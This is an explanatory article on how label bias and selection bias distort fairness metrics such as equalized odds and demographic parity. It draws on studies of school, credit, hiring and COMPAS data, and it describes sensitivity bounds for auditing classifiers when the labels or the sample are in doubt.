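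The two experiments differ in more than their base rates. Black people are half of the data in Experiment A but only 8% in Experiment B, where the groups may also differ in other features. The arithmetic gives good reason to think that base rates matter, but the experiments don't isolate their effect. They also cover only one task, one type of model and one strength of each bias. Other researchers can't repeat them because of contractual limits on the data.

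The most serious problem is that the study calculated error rates from the labels it had deliberately biased. In the dataset with label bias, white people are labelled positive at scores of at least 0.3 and Black people at scores of at least 0.7, and the TPR gap compares these two groups. A model that ignores race and accepts everyone with a score above 0.5 would accept all of the Black people labelled positive but only some of the white people, so it would appear to favour Black people under equal opportunity. A gap in this metric therefore shows that something is wrong, but not which group the model disadvantages.

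This problem doesn't arise in the dataset with selection bias alone. Inclusion depends only on race and on whether the score reaches 0.5, which is also the cut-off for the label. TPR and FPR therefore keep their true values, apart from random variation, and any gap reflects how a model trained on the skewed sample would treat the full population. Hinnefeld and colleagues could not have distinguished accurate readings from misleading ones, because they didn't test the same model on clean data.

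### The same model on a biased and a clean test set

Legast and colleagues made that comparison. They build on a framework by Favier and colleagues, which treats the available data as a distorted copy of a "fair world". Their fair world was education data in which male and female students passed at similar rates, and they treated male students as the disadvantaged group.

| Dataset | Students | Male | Pass rate, male minus female |
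|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese course | 649 | 40.9% | −5.7 points |
| Portuguese course, balanced | 532 | 50% | 0 |
| Online science course | 7,040 | 81.7% | −2.5 points |
| Online social science course | 7,632 | 11.6% | −2.6 points |

The researchers added label bias by subtracting a penalty from every male student's score, adding random noise, and applying the pass mark to the result. The penalty equals the bias intensity times half the range of scores. With grades from 0 to 20, an intensity of 0.3 would subtract three points, so a boy with a grade of 12 would probably be labeled "fail" when the pass mark is 10.

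They also removed students in three ways. Random selection removes male students regardless of their results. Self-selection removes male students with low scores more often, as when weaker candidates from one group are less likely to apply for a job. "Malicious selection" removes male students who passed and female students who failed, at random within each category.

The researchers varied the intensity of the added bias from 0 to 0.9. They trained neural networks, decision trees and random forests, either without a fairness correction or with one of eight, and evaluated every model on both the biased and the clean version of its test set. Their five metrics included accuracy and statistical parity, both defined in the usual way, and equalized odds, which they measured as the larger of the between-group gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate.

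The other two metrics look for unfairness between individuals. The consistency metric compares each person's prediction with those of the five most similar people, and gives credit only if at least four of the five match. The generalized entropy index measures how unevenly a model distributes benefits. Each person's benefit b is 1 for a correct decision, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative, and the index is:

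½ × [average of b² / (average of b)² − 1]

It is zero when everyone has the same benefit.

### What label bias did to the five metrics

Under label bias, statistical parity and consistency had the same values on both test sets because neither formula uses labels. Accuracy, equalized odds and the entropy index, which use labels, all differed between the two sets.

The hiring example shows how misleading those differences can be. The table compares a model that copies the assessors' biased labels with one that accepts all the qualified applicants and no others.

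| | Copying model, recorded labels | Copying model, true outcomes | Perfect model, recorded labels | Perfect model, true outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Acceptance-rate gap | 30 points | 30 points | 20 points | 20 points |
| Equalized odds gap | 0 | 33.3 points | 12.5 points | 0 |
| Entropy index | 0 | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0 |

An auditor with only the recorded labels would wrongly prefer the copying model on three of the four metrics. Legast and colleagues found similar reversals with trained models. Some of the corrections that looked worst on biased data were the best on clean data. The entropy index always showed more unfairness on the clean test set than on the biased one, as it does for the copying model.

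This form of label bias probably makes a model look better than random label errors would. A three-point penalty changes the label of a boy who scored 11 but not of one who scored 18, so the wrong labels are concentrated near the pass mark, among students a model is more likely to reject. As in the hiring example, label errors among people the model rejects raise its measured TPR, while random errors do not.

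Legast and colleagues' comparison also pools mild and extreme bias. At an intensity of 0.9, every boy would lose nine points out of 20, so before noise is added, only those with at least 19 would still pass. The comparison is good evidence that biased labels distort these metrics, but we can infer little about an ordinary dataset from the largest distortions.

### Why selection bias moved equalized odds less

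Under selection bias, all five metrics differed between the two test sets, though generally by less than the label-based metrics did under label bias. Equalized odds and consistency differed least. Under self-selection, statistical parity made models look fairer than they were, because the male students left in the test set were unusually strong. Under malicious selection, it made models look less fair than they were.

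The small shift in equalized odds matches the earlier arithmetic for malicious selection, where removal depends only on group and outcome. Suppose the hiring data lose, at random, half of Group 1's unqualified applicants and half of Group 2's qualified ones. The screen's acceptance rates become 60% for Group 1 and 30.6% for Group 2, so the gap grows from 12 to 29.4 points. TPR is still 80% and FPR still 20% in both groups.

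Legast and colleagues saw some change in equalized odds, but chance probably explains much of it. They divided the data into five parts, so a test set from the Portuguese course has about 130 students. At an intensity of 0.9, malicious selection would leave roughly four boys who passed and one girl who failed. The boys' TPR could then change only in steps of 25 points, and the girls' FPR would be either 0% or 100%. Because this version of equalized odds takes the larger of two absolute gaps, averaging over test sets does not cancel out chance errors in opposite directions.

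Chance also complicates the statement that every type of selection affects all five metrics. Random selection leaves each group's acceptance rate, TPR and FPR the same on average, so any change in statistical parity or equalized odds comes from chance variation in a smaller sample of students. Overall accuracy can also change because removing male students gives female students more weight in the average.

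Self-selection should cause a real shift in equalized odds because it depends on the score as well as the outcome. Among boys who passed, those with the lowest grades are the most likely to be missing from the data, and the model was probably less likely to accept them. Among boys who failed, the weakest are missing, which leaves those the model is more likely to accept by mistake. Both TPR and FPR should therefore rise for boys, as they did for Group 2 when the data lost half of its applicants without a degree. The effect should be weaker in the online courses, whose scores have only four levels (distinction, pass, fail and withdrawn), so students with the same outcome differ little in score.

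Selection bias can distort the error-rate gaps that equalized odds relies on. De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues generated artificial datasets of 25,000 people in which some kinds of people were more likely than others to enter the labelled data, even among those in the same group with the same outcome. They compared the measured gaps in TPR, FPR and PPV with the true ones. The average error grew with the strength of the selection, reaching 25 to 40 points at the highest level. An auditor can therefore rely on error-rate gaps only with good reason to believe that people in the same group with the same outcome were equally likely to enter the data.

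### Does a small gap in pass rates make the data fair?

Legast and colleagues assume that the original school data have correct labels and a representative sample, and they chose the datasets for their small gaps in pass rates. A small gap is weak evidence for either assumption. The hiring data would look ideal by this standard if so many of Group 2's unqualified applicants withdrew that the groups' apparent base rates became equal.

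The balanced version of the Portuguese data has a similar problem. The researchers created it by deleting the records of 117 girls who had passed, so that equal numbers of boys and girls remained and equal numbers of each had passed, which is itself selection by group and outcome. The online courses may also attract unusual students, since men make up 82% of one and 12% of the other. The data also count withdrawing as a negative outcome alongside failing, although students may withdraw for reasons unrelated to ability.

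These doubts matter less for comparing test sets than for deciding which models are fair. Legast and colleagues argue that the original data still provide a baseline for measuring the effect of added bias, and they are right about the comparison. Even if some of the original grades were wrong, subtracting points from boys' scores would still leave statistical parity unchanged and alter equalized odds. But a model can be called fair for matching the original data only if those data are correct.

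The choice of datasets also makes the results less useful to an auditor whose data has unequal base rates. When pass rates are nearly equal, an accurate model can nearly satisfy both statistical parity and equalized odds, so bias is easy to recognize as a departure from zero. Experiment A had the same advantage. Hinnefeld and colleagues' metrics worked poorly in Experiment B, and Legast and colleagues did not test a comparable case.

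Some datasets include both a biased and a fairer label for each person, so researchers don't have to add the bias themselves. *ABCFair* (2024) used one such dataset on school performance and found that as models became fairer, their accuracy fell when measured against the biased labels but rose when measured against the unbiased ones. This supports the finding that biased labels distort accuracy, although someone still had to decide which labels were unbiased. Legast and colleagues report that such datasets are still very scarce.

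## What biased training data does to models tested on clean data

Suppose the employer trains a new screen on the assessors' labels, which wrongly mark a third of Group 2's qualified applicants as unqualified, and then tests it on the true outcomes. A clean test set avoids the measurement errors described so far, so any gap in the results comes from the model.

If the assessors' errors are random and the model uses group membership, the model learns to multiply Group 2's probabilities by two-thirds. The 60 applicants who scored 0.8 then score 0.53, and the 320 who scored 0.6 score 0.40. Both scores are below the cut-off of 0.6, so the screen accepts nobody from Group 2. The group's TPR falls from 80% to zero, while Group 1's stays at 80%.

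Missing records do less harm if they are missing at random. A model trained on a random tenth of Group 2's records would learn the original probabilities on average, though less precisely.

### Flipped labels and missing people

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* reports experiments on five tabular datasets and two sets of medical images. To create underrepresentation, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data. To create label bias, they changed 20%, 80% or all of that group's positive labels to negative. They left the test data unaltered and repeated each experiment ten times.

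The table gives the average TPR gap in percentage points for logistic regression on the tabular data and neural networks on the images. In every dataset, the positive label was the desirable one.

| Dataset and disadvantaged group | Unaltered | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of positives flipped | All positives flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (US incomes), women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
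| Adult, unmarried or divorced people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (US communities), not white | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (US employment), not white | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 | 0.79 |
| NIH chest X-rays, women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 1.00 |
| Fitzpatrick17k skin images, dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |

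Removing 80% of the group never changed the gap by more than three points. In the Adult data, flipping 20% of women's positive labels raised the gap by 13 points, as much as removing all the women did. A small sample of a group still shows how features relate to outcomes, and a model trained without the group can apply what it learned from the other group. A model trained on flipped labels learns a false relationship, and more data with the same errors reinforces it.

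The models' inputs excluded the protected attribute, so the models could learn the bias only through proxies, features that correlate with group membership. The last column shows how well a classifier could identify the group from the other features, measured as the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The four rows with the strongest proxies also have the largest gaps when all the positive labels were wrong. Label bias widened the gap less as the researchers removed the strongest proxies one by one.

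However, both groups can be harmed even when the gap between them is small. In the Folktables data, where proxies were weak, flipping the disadvantaged group's labels also lowered the advantaged group's TPR. The model could not distinguish the groups well, so it rejected more qualified people from both.

Legast and colleagues found a similar contrast in their school data. Label bias seriously harmed accuracy and fairness, while randomly removing male students had almost no effect in the two large online courses. When the models had all 17 features, self-selection and malicious selection, which depend on students' results, also did little harm except at extreme intensities. With only nine features, mostly background information such as region and previous education, the models relied more on gender and became less fair.

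The hiring example suggests that better features help because they move people away from the cut-off, so the same distortion changes fewer decisions. If half of Group 2's unqualified applicants are missing from the training data, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 rise to 0.89 and 0.75, and every decision stays the same. If half of the qualified applicants are missing instead, the scores fall to 0.67 and 0.43. The 60 strongest applicants still pass, but the 320 who were exactly at the cut-off do not, and TPR falls to 16%.

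### When leaving a group out seems to help

*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* compared training data that left out the disadvantaged group with training data that included it but had a fifth of its positive labels flipped. Leaving the group out gave a smaller TPR gap in six of eight comparisons. The researchers conclude that adding more members of a group without checking their labels can do the group more harm than good.

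The evidence that leaving people out of the training data narrows the gap is weak. In five of the six comparisons, the improvement was smaller than its standard deviation. For marital status, the improvement was 13 points with a standard deviation of 6, but the gap shrank by 7 points even when the labels were unaltered. For the chest X-rays, leaving women out widened the gap by about 3 points. The study's "unbiased" test sets are also only random samples of the original data, so the COMPAS labels, for example, still record arrests.

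Leaving a group out can work only if features predict the outcome in much the same way for everyone. Legast and colleagues got good results with this method in the online courses with reduced features, where men and women passed at similar rates, but not in the much smaller Portuguese course. The method would suit the hiring data poorly. Nobody in Group 1 has a true score of 0.6, so a model trained only on that group would have little basis for scoring the 320 people in Group 2 who do.

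A more useful recommendation from the same experiments is to reserve scarce, carefully labelled data about a disadvantaged group for testing. A developer might train a decent model without data on the group, but needs that data to measure how the model treats its members. The researchers warn against using their results as an excuse to neglect inclusion.

### Training a model to satisfy a metric

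The employer could also require the new screen to satisfy a fairness metric during training, but would have to calculate that metric from the same biased labels. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) analysed which metrics such a model still satisfies when it makes decisions about a population with correct labels.

In one analysis, a firm sets a separate cut-off for each group on a single score, and people with higher scores are more likely to be qualified. Past decision makers recognized only a share β of the disadvantaged group's qualified members, and this share was the same at every score. If a member of that group with score x has a true probability γ(x) of being qualified, the probability in the training data is β × γ(x).

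As with the assessors' random errors, the group's acceptance rate and TPR stay the same at every cut-off, but its FPR changes. A pair of cut-offs that equalizes acceptance rates or TPRs in the biased data therefore also equalizes them in clean data. Equal FPRs in the biased data generally don't remain equal in clean data, so equalized odds can fail there too.

A constraint of this kind could save Group 2 from exclusion in the hiring example. The cut-off of 0.6 makes sense if the employer loses 1.5 times as much by accepting an unqualified applicant as it gains by accepting a qualified one. By the assessors' labels, the original screen's decisions are worth 400 − 1.5 × 100 = 250 in Group 1 and 160 − 1.5 × 220 = −170 in Group 2. An employer who trusted the labels would therefore reject all of Group 2. But if the two TPRs must be equal, rejecting everyone in Group 2 means accepting no qualified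 applicants from Group 1 either. The employer then does best to keep the original screen, which is worth 80 in total.

Satisfying the fairness metric does not undo all the damage from biased training data. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that label bias against one group tends to raise the acceptance cut-offs for both groups under these constraints. The firm then rejects qualified people it would have accepted with correct data, even if it rejects them at equal rates in both groups.

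Liao and Naghizadeh tested their analysis on credit scores for Black and white borrowers from FICO, a US credit-scoring company. They treated the recorded repayment probabilities as correct, lowered those of Black borrowers in the training data, and assumed that a default costs a lender ten times what a repaid loan earns. Demographic parity and equal true positive rates (TPR) held, but the gap in false positive rates rose from under one percentage point to about four. Equalized odds also held fairly well, which they attribute to the fact that its equal-TPR requirement largely determined the cut-offs in these data.

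Without a fairness constraint, the lender refused every Black borrower at fairly low levels of bias. A default loses the lender ten times what a repaid loan earns, so a loan is worthwhile only if the probability of repayment exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. If the data understate every Black borrower's probability of repayment by a tenth, even someone certain to repay appears to have a 90% chance and is refused.

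Liao and Naghizadeh also flipped labels in the Adult and German credit data and trained models under each constraint. The table shows how quickly the gap in each constrained metric grew on unaltered test data. A slope of 0.187, for example, means that flipping another 10% of the labels added about 1.9 percentage points to the gap.

| Constraint | Adult: women's positives flipped | German: under-30s' positives flipped | Adult: men's negatives flipped | German: over-30s' negatives flipped |
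|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.007 | −0.015 | 0.001 | −0.005 |
| Equal TPR | 0.019 | 0.068 | 0.544 | 0.007 |
| Equal FPR | 0.059 | 0.187 | 0.028 | 0.003 |
| Equalized odds | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.575 | 0.166 |

When label errors favour the advantaged group, the prediction for TPR and FPR is reversed, because the errors add unqualified people to the recorded positives. Equal TPR failed badly in the Adult data when the errors were in men's negative labels. It held in the German data, where there were few unqualified over-30s to mislabel and both groups' TPRs were already high. Demographic parity was stable in all four tests. When the errors affected the disadvantaged group's positives, equal TPR was more stable than equal FPR, but the difference was small in the Adult data.

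The theory requires label errors to be unrelated to the score. If the assessors mainly underrate applicants without degrees, a model can learn the pattern and give both groups the same recorded TPR while rejecting more of Group 2's qualified people, as the model that copied their labels did. Errors in the features also change the result. In an experiment on synthetic data, Liao and Naghizadeh understated the scores of qualified people in the disadvantaged group. Equal FPR held, but demographic parity and equal TPR did not.

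### Which corrections suit which bias

A developer can also change the data before training or the decisions afterwards, instead of constraining the training itself. An earlier paper, *On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (Sharma, Deshpande and Shah, 2023), tested many such methods on four standard datasets and a synthetic one. The researchers removed members of the disadvantaged group from the training data at 100 combinations of rates, with one rate for positives and one for negatives. Separately, they flipped positive labels at ten rates. They left the test data unaltered.

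Many correction methods became much less fair and less accurate as bias in the training data increased, and plain logistic regression with no correction was often fairer. Results changed least for two forms of reweighing and the exponentiated gradient method, which trains a randomized mixture of models under a fairness constraint. Basic reweighing still left larger gaps between groups than the other two.

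Reweighing gives each training record a weight that depends on its group and label, so that positive labels become equally common in every group. Sharma and colleagues prove that it limits the damage from underrepresentation, but the limit is very loose. It depends on α, the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by the size of the largest. In the hiring data α is 300/700, so even with unlimited data the theorem allows an error about 203 times the lowest possible one (16/α³). If the lowest possible error is above about 0.5%, this limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The theorem does not cover label bias.

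Legast and colleagues compared reweighing with several other methods:

- **Massaging** changes the training labels of people near the decision boundary until positive labels are equally common in both groups.
- **Removing the protected attribute** leaves the other features in place.
- **Post-processing for equalized odds** randomly changes some of a finished model's decisions to equalize its recorded TPR and FPR across groups.
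- **Reject-option classification** changes a finished model's least confident decisions, always in the disadvantaged group's favour, to improve a chosen metric. The version in the table uses demographic parity.

The table gives their overall assessment on clean test data, leaving aside the most extreme levels of bias.

| Method | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
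| Reweighing | Helped | Nearly restored the clean result | Nearly restored the clean result |
| Massaging | Helped | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |
| Removing the protected attribute | Helped | Nearly restored the clean result | Nearly restored the clean result |
| Post-processing for equalized odds | No benefit or some harm | No benefit or some harm | No benefit or some harm |
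| Reject-option classification | Nearly restored the clean result | Added significant unfairness | Added significant unfairness |

The hiring example helps explain why reweighing suits selection bias better than label bias. Group 1's training data are correct in every row below, and its TPR stays at 80%.

| Group 2's training data | New score of the 60 who had 0.8 | New score of the 320 who had 0.6 | Group 2's true TPR |
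|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 80% |
| Half of the qualified missing | 0.67 | 0.43 | 16% |
| The same, reweighed | 0.83 | 0.65 | 80% |
| A third of the qualified mislabelled | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0% |
| The same, reweighed | 0.71 | 0.59 | 16% |

Reweighing makes up for qualified people who are missing at random, because the ones who remain are typical and get more weight. It only partly offsets the harm when qualified people are wrongly labeled negative, because they stay in the data as recorded failures alongside the correct labels that get extra weight. In both cases, reweighing sets both groups' base rates to about 35%, although the true rates are 50% and 30%. It happens to restore every decision when people are missing, but it would not recover the true probabilities in either case.

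Massaging changes labels directly, so it can correct label bias if it chooses the right people. Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong labels can take the data further from the truth. With the assessors' labels, massaging would promote 150 people in Group 2 and demote 150 in Group 1 to equalize the base rates. If it promoted the highest-scoring people in Group 2, only about 57 of them would really be qualified. Everyone it demoted in Group 1 would be qualified, because that group's labels were correct.

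Selection bias leaves the labels correct, so massaging introduces label bias by changing them. Under self-selection, the male students who remain have unusually good results, so a model trained on them already tends to overrate men. Massaging and reject-option classification, as Legast and colleagues set them up, can change outcomes only in men's favour, which adds to the error.

Removing the protected attribute worked well in the school data because men and women passed at similar rates and the other features revealed little about gender. In the hiring example, it would help only the 60 people in Group 2 who have the same score as Group 1's accepted applicants. The 320 people with a true score of 0.6 all belong to Group 2, so their other features still identify their group, and the model would still learn a score of 0.40 for them.

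Post-processing for equalized odds relies on recorded error rates. The assessors' labels make the original hiring screen appear to have a 7.5-point gap in false positive rates, so the method would change decisions that already satisfied equalized odds. Where it reduced gaps in the school data, it usually made the model less accurate.

Developers rarely have clean outcomes to check a correction against. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied one post-processing tool to real datasets that had no clean version. The tool narrowed the gap in acceptance rates between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it had been more than 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it had been less than 5. These results show only whether the tool met its target on the available data, which may have been wrong.

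Narla also describes a 2026 hiring study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled data to equalize base rates. The usual metrics then suggested parity, but a disparity of about 10% remained when the researchers measured it with data from an audit study.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Panda and Tristan found that models trained on biased data could be more accurate on unbiased data if they had a fairness correction. They simulated data in which two groups had equal base rates, then added label bias and selection bias to produce the training data. Researchers often assume that making a model fairer makes it less accurate, and many experiments seem to confirm this. Wick and colleagues argue that earlier studies acknowledged label bias when designing fair models, but then measured accuracy against the same biased labels.

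The hiring example shows the same reversal. The table compares the unconstrained model, which rejects all of Group 2, with the model constrained to have equal TPRs.

| Model trained on the assessors' labels | Accuracy on those labels | Accuracy on true outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 80% | 75% |
| Equal TPR | 77% | 80% |

A simulation can show that such cases exist, but not how common they are. In the NeurIPS reviews of *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), one reviewer objected that all the experiments used synthetic data and criticized the proposed training method for assuming that its unlabelled data were fair.

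Favier and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing two purposes of a fairness constraint. A constraint imposed on accurate data as a legal requirement can only exclude models, so the best remaining model may be less accurate. If the data are a distorted record of a world in which the fairness criterion holds, the constraint adds information about that world and can bring a model closer to it.

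If groups have equal base rates in a fair world, a model that predicts that world correctly still satisfies demographic parity when the labels are biased, but fails it on a sample that overrepresents positives in only one group. Sharma and colleagues cite a related proof by Blum and Stangl for equal true positive rates (TPR). Under Blum and Stangl's model of label bias and underrepresentation, the most accurate classifier that satisfies equal TPR on the biased data is also the most accurate on unbiased data.

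There is also evidence from data on real students. In Legast and colleagues' experiments, several methods improved both accuracy and all the fairness metrics on clean test data. *ABCFair* found that methods that balanced accuracy and fairness better on biased labels did worse on unbiased labels, so the usual way of ranking methods can favour the wrong ones.

Despite these results, accuracy and demographic parity can still conflict. Legast and colleagues chose data in which men and women passed at similar rates, so nearly the same decisions would maximize accuracy and satisfy demographic parity. In the hiring data, a perfect screen would accept 500 people from Group 1 and 300 from Group 2. An employer required to accept 400 from each would have to reject 100 qualified people and accept 100 unqualified ones, reducing accuracy from 100% to 90%. Correct labels can't prevent that loss of accuracy,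 though an employer might accept it for other reasons, such as a legal duty or a wish to make up for unequal schooling.

*The Implicit Fairness Criterion of Unconstrained Learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2019) proves that as a score gets closer to the best possible prediction, it more strongly violates two criteria: that scores be unrelated to group, and that they be unrelated to group among people with the same outcome.

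*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (Sharma, Koç and colleagues, November 2026) presents a method for estimating the size of the trade-off, measured as the lowest possible error rate for each permitted gap in acceptance rates or TPR. The method needs only each person's group and probability of a positive outcome. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate rule accepts everyone with a probability of at least 50%. The constraint raises this cut-off for one group and lowers it for the other. For demographic parity with two equally large groups, the cut-offs might become 60% and 40%.

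The researchers describe the trade-off as inherent to a given distribution of data. Their theorems assume correct probabilities, and the researchers leave a full treatment of noisy probabilities to future work. For the Adult data, they estimated the probabilities with a model trained on recorded labels, so any bias in those labels carries over into the estimated trade-off. If the employer estimated probabilities from the assessors' labels, the method would use 0.53 and 0.40 instead of the true values, 0.8 and 0.6. It would then count the equal-TPR model as less accurate than the one that rejects all of Group 2.

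## Putting bounds on a metric when the labels or the sample are in doubt

An auditor who doubts the assessors' labels may not have correct ones, but can still calculate how much a conclusion depends on the doubtful labels. In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor assumes that the data are wrong by at most a stated amount and works out the range of values the true metric could take. The range widens as the stated amount grows.

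Fogliato and colleagues calculate how many wrong labels it would take to overturn a finding about fairness. They took the idea from causal inference, where researchers often report how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain away a finding.

### Bounds from a limited number of wrong labels

The method starts from four cells, which divide a group by recorded label and decision. With the assessors' labels, Group 2's cells are:

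| Group 2 | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as qualified | a = 16% | b = 4% |
| Recorded as unqualified | c = 22% | d = 58% |

Suppose the errors run in one direction only, so that some people recorded as negative are really positive but nobody recorded as positive is really negative. Let α be the share of the whole group that these hidden positives make up. In the hiring example α is 10%, because the assessors mislabelled 100 of Group 2's 1,000 applicants. Some of the hidden positives are people the screen accepted (α₁) and the rest are people it rejected (α₀). Moving them all to the correct row gives the true rates:

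true FPR = (c − α₁) / (c + d − α)

true FNR = (b + α₀) / (a + b + α)

true PPV = (a + α₁) / (a + c)

An auditor who knows α but not how it splits can try the two extremes, in which the screen accepted all the hidden positives or none of them. This gives the bounds that Fogliato and colleagues prove, provided that c and d are each at least as large as α:

(c − α) / (c + d − α) ≤ true FPR ≤ c / (c + d − α)

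b / (a + b + α) ≤ true FNR ≤ (b + α) / (a + b + α)

a / (a + c) ≤ true PPV ≤ (a + α) / (a + c)

For Group 2, the true FPR must lie between 17.1% and 31.4%, the FNR between 13.3% and 46.7%, and the PPV between 42.1% and 68.4%. The true values fall within all three ranges.

| Mislabelled applicants the screen accepted | FPR | FNR | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 31.4% | 46.7% | 42.1% |
| 50 of 100 | 24.3% | 30.0% | 55.3% |
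| 80 of 100 (the real split) | 20.0% | 20.0% | 63.2% |
| 100 of 100 | 17.1% | 13.3% | 68.4% |
| Rates by the recorded labels | 27.5% | 20.0% | 42.1% |

One unknown number determines all three rates, so an auditor can't combine the highest FPR with the lowest FNR and call the result a possible case.

An auditor can rule out some combinations of true error rates without knowing how many labels are wrong. The true FNR is below the recorded 20% only if the screen accepted more than 80% of the hidden positives, and the true FPR is above the recorded 27.5% only if it accepted fewer than 27.5% of them. These conditions can't both hold. More generally, if a screen accepts recorded positives more often than recorded negatives, one-sided label errors can't make its FNR look too high and its FPR look too low at the same time.

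### How many errors would overturn a finding

An auditor can also use the same formulas in reverse to find the smallest number of label errors that would change an audit's conclusion. By the assessors' labels, the screen fails predictive parity, with a PPV of 80% in Group 1 and 42.1% in Group 2. The true PPVs could be equal only if the assessors had mislabelled at least 144 of the Group 2 applicants the screen accepted. An auditor who is sure that there were no more than 100 errors can report the failure with confidence.

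The recorded gap of 7.5 points in FPR is less secure, because 75 errors among accepted applicants would be enough to produce it. The finding that the screen satisfies equal opportunity is even less secure, because 14 errors among rejected applicants would put the true gap in TPR outside a tolerance of 5 points. Equal opportunity holds in the example, but the auditor could defend that conclusion only with good evidence that the assessors had missed almost no one.

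### COMPAS if both groups reoffend equally often

A common response to ProPublica's findings was that the gaps in error rates merely reflected unequal reoffending rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by assuming that 12% of white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, which makes the two groups' true reoffending rates equal. The ranges below are calculated from the rounded rates in the earlier COMPAS table.

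| | Black defendants, recorded | White defendants, recorded | White defendants, possible true values |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 45% | 23% | 4% to 29% |
| FNR | 28% | 48% | 37% to 60% |
| PPV | 62% | 59% | 59% to 94% |

However the hidden reoffenders are split between high and low risk, white defendants' FPR stays below 45% and their FNR stays above 28%. Both disparities in error rates would therefore remain, and at least one would be larger than recorded. Both would be larger than recorded if the tool classified between 23% and 52% of the hidden reoffenders as high risk. PPV could be equal for the two groups, but only if the tool classified about a tenth of the hidden reoffenders as high risk, which is less than half the rate for white defendants with no recorded new offence.

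A small share of hidden reoffenders could overturn the finding that COMPAS is calibrated, which its defenders cited in its favour. On the recorded arrests, COMPAS passed a standard statistical test of whether defendants with the same score are rearrested equally often in both groups. If 7% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, it would fail that test whatever their scores, and 4% could be enough, depending on their scores. In another version of the test, 20 hidden reoffenders could change the result if they all had a score of 8. When the researchers ruled out such concentrations by assuming that at most a tenth of the reoffenders at any score were hidden, the number rose only to 30.

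Label errors can also account for an apparent failure. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk tool from Pennsylvania sentencing records and found that it overestimated white offenders' risk of rearrest. But the tool could still be calibrated for reoffending if 1,001 of the white reoffenders in the test data (6.9%) had escaped arrest. A developer who lowered white offenders' scores to correct the tool might therefore add a bias, and would certainly widen the difference in outcomes between the groups.

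### Two assumptions behind the bounds

In their COMPAS analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that there were no false arrests and that the records for Black defendants are correct. They call both assumptions implausible in practice but adopt them to keep the presentation simple.

The same formulas work without the assumption about Black defendants, because each group's bounds depend only on that group's errors. However, the range of possible gaps between the groups widens. In the hiring example, if Group 1's records are correct, Group 2's true TPR could be anywhere from 26.7 points lower than Group 1's to 6.7 points higher. If the assessors could also have missed 50 of Group 1's qualified applicants, the range is from 28.5 points lower to 13.9 points higher. In court data, the auditor can't tell which group has the higher FNR without a limit on the number of hidden reoffenders in each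 group.

Allowing errors in both directions widens the ranges further. If the assessors mislabelled 100 of Group 2's qualified applicants and also recorded 50 unqualified applicants as qualified, the group's true FNR could be anything from 0% to 56%, compared with 13.3% to 46.7% when only the first kind of error is allowed. Police sometimes arrest people for crimes they did not commit, so an auditor of a reoffending tool has reason to allow for some errors of the second kind.

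### Searching every causal model that fits the data

Each change of assumptions in this approach calls for new algebra. Fawkes and colleagues replaced the algebra with a computer search, so that an auditor can combine several kinds of bias and try different assumptions quickly. The auditor needs only each person's group, label and decision, and the procedure has three steps:

1. Draw a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For label bias, a person's group and features affect both the true outcome and the model's decision. The true outcome and the group then affect the recorded label, and the features may affect it too. Since the auditor may not have the features, the method replaces them with an unobserved variable.
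2. Choose a sensitivity parameter, which limits the amount of bias. For label bias, it is the share of people whose recorded label is wrong. For selection bias, it is the share of the population missing from the data. The auditor can add other knowledge at this point, such as that there were no false arrests.
3. Search all the causal models that agree with the graph, the data and the limit, and find the smallest and largest values of the fairness metric among them.

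The search is feasible because the variables have only a few possible values. A yes-or-no variable can depend on another in only four ways: it can always be yes, always be no, match the other, or be its opposite. Every causal model is therefore a set of probabilities over a finite list of such possibilities, and a solver can search for the set that makes the metric largest or smallest. If the solver stops early, its bounds are still valid but may be wider than necessary. When Fawkes and colleagues repeated the COMPAS analysis this way, their results matched the algebraic bounds at every point they checked.

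Their framework also covers what they call "extra-classificatory policies", a problem distinct from wrong labels and missing people. A bank that decides who gets a loan also sets the interest rate, and a higher rate makes default more likely. If the bank charges one group more, it creates some of the difference in repayment that its model then predicts. Here the sensitivity parameter is the average effect of the policy on the outcome.

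### How common the biases are, and which metrics are fragile

In their survey of 14 fairness datasets, Fawkes and colleagues looked for all three problems.

| Problem | Share of datasets |
|---|---|
| Label is a poor proxy for the true outcome | 69% |
| Selection bias | 85% |
| The organisation's other policies affect the outcome | 85% |
| At least one of the three | 100% |
| At least two | 92% |
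| All three | 61% |

The count is slightly uncertain, since the percentages fit 13 datasets better than 14 and the paper's appendix classifies only 12. The entries are also judgements about how each dataset came about, not measurements of how much bias it contains. For example, a bank's marketing data count as having selection bias because they cover only customers who answered the phone, which may or may not matter much. The survey gives an auditor good reason to expect these problems, but no basis for choosing a value for the sensitivity parameter.

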